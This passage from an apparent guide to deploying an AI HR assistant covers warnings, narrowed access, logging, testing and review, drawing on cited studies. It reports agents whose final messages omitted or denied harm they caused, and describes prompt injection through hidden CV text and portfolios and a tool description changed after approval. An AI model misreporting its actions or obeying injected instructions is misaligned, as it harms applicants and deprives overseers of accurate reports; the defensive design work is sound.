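A warning to the agent can prevent some mistakes before they reach a person. Wang and colleagues took rebuilds in which a model had repeatedly caused harm and changed one thing at a time. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Change | Sessions with harm |
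|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool result | 83–98% |
| The rule again in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest figure, causing harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The neutral note was as long as the full warning, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement. Stating the consequence made a large difference. In the Replit rebuild, the agent learned that running the tests would wipe the live database, not just that the two shared an address.

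A safer way to finish the task helped much more when the user mentioned it. Harm stayed between 67% and 100% when the safer option was available but unmentioned, and fell to between 17% and 60% when the user named it in the request.

For the two Sam Taylors, the HR system could add a warning to its search results: "Two applicants have this name. Writing to the wrong record may reject the wrong person." The system can count matching names without a model. But somebody has to foresee a hazard to write a warning about it, and 62% is still a high rate of harm. A warning should therefore supplement narrower access and approval.

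### The HR assistant before and after

By this point the reviewer has settled what the assistant can do:

| Task | Before | After | Failure removed | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read CVs | In the session that writes and sends | In separate sessions with no tools | A CV makes the assistant send out other applicants' data | Hidden skills raise an applicant's own score |
| Write to records | All applicant and staff records, including deletion | Scores for this vacancy only, with earlier versions kept | Deleted records and altered staff files | A score goes on the wrong applicant's record |
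| Send email | The manager's whole mailbox | Templates only, to the address on file, with approval for decisions | Deleted mail and private data sent to strangers | The wrong applicant gets a rejection that the manager failed to check |
| Open web pages | Any site | No access | Instructions hidden in a portfolio | None from this source |
| Reject applicants | Automatic below a certain score | Only after the manager reads the application | Rejections that no person considered | Unfair scores influence her judgment |

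Access controls affect unfair rejections less than any other failure. A session with no tools can still give lower scores to people with gaps in their employment. The fixed form may even add a new kind of unfairness. An applicant who ran an army supply depot might get a zero for "years of warehouse experience", though a person reading the CV would see the experience was relevant.

Reading 300 applications properly, at two minutes each, would take ten hours. If the manager reads only the highest-scoring ones, her approval of the other rejections means little. She could also read a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores. This might reveal a pattern, but it wouldn't protect applicants outside the sample. The wholesaler would still need to compare selection rates between groups and test pairs of matching CVs.

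### 6. Set logging

Logging should start before the tests, because the agent's own reports of what it did are unreliable. In the rebuilds by Wang and colleagues, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and the one from GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. The logs should be kept in a separate account, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete them.

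Logs of CVs contain personal data, so the wholesaler can't keep everything forever. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a set period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They recommend longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Hiring is a good case for longer storage, since an applicant may dispute a rejection years later. The wholesaler also can't assume its AI supplier will have a copy, because some business customers have agreements under which the supplier stores nothing.

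### 7. Test before release

The tester works on a copy of the HR system, with invented applicants and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the company. The test set includes two people with the same name, a CV with a hidden instruction, a CV with hidden skills, and an applicant with a missing email address. Each case has an ordinary version for comparison. Afterwards the tester checks the records and the outgoing mail, not the assistant's summary.

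A single test run without harm is weak evidence of safety. In a reconstruction of unapproved wiki edits, Wang and colleagues saw harm in one of three sessions, then in 12 of 30 when they repeated it. Even 30 sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of about 11%. The tester should therefore use most repetitions to test irreversible actions.

The manager should take part in the test too. If the tester slips a rejection for the wrong Sam Taylor into a batch of otherwise correct messages, the result will show whether her approval works as a safeguard.

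### 8. Review after each change of model or tool

A new model can be worse than the old one at some things and better at others. GPT-5.6 was worse at some things in OpenAI's own tests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided harm in five rebuilds where at least four earlier models had caused it. Wang and colleagues report that running their tests on one model cost between $0.54 and $47. The wholesaler would also have to pay someone to check the results, but the computing cost is too low to be a reason to skip the test.

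Tools can change without announcement. In another of the team's rebuilds, a publisher altered a tool's description after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the program stored the approval under the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it checked a hash of the description before each call. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. This check would not detect a change to the tool's code that left the description the same, so the wholesaler should also ask suppliers to announce updates.

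A change in how people work should also trigger a review, for example when a vacancy attracts more applications than the manager has time to read.

### What to log

The framework of Ezell and colleagues divides the useful facts into activity logs, system documentation and tool information. For the HR assistant, they would include:

| Kind of information | What to record |
|---|---|
| Activity | The standing instructions, the manager's request, the text extracted from each CV, the model's written reasoning if available, every action and result, and the time and session of each |
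| System | The exact model and version, its settings, the version of the surrounding software, and a history of changes to all of them |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it could do, which credential it used and how the assistant got it, any errors, and the state of the record before and after each action |

The wholesaler should add who approved each message, what the screen showed them and how long they looked at it. It should also keep the original CV file, because the extracted text alone doesn't show which words were invisible to a reader.

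Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors, contextual factors and what they call cognitive errors, which are visible mistakes in how an agent handles information. If the assistant rejects the wrong Sam Taylor, the fact that two applicants share a name is a contextual factor. If the log shows that the search tool returned only one of them, the surrounding software was at fault, and a better model would probably have made the same mistake. If the tool returned both applicants and the assistant picked the wrong one, the agent made the error, and a warning or an applicant number might have prevented it. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so an investigator should check that reasoning against the recorded actions.
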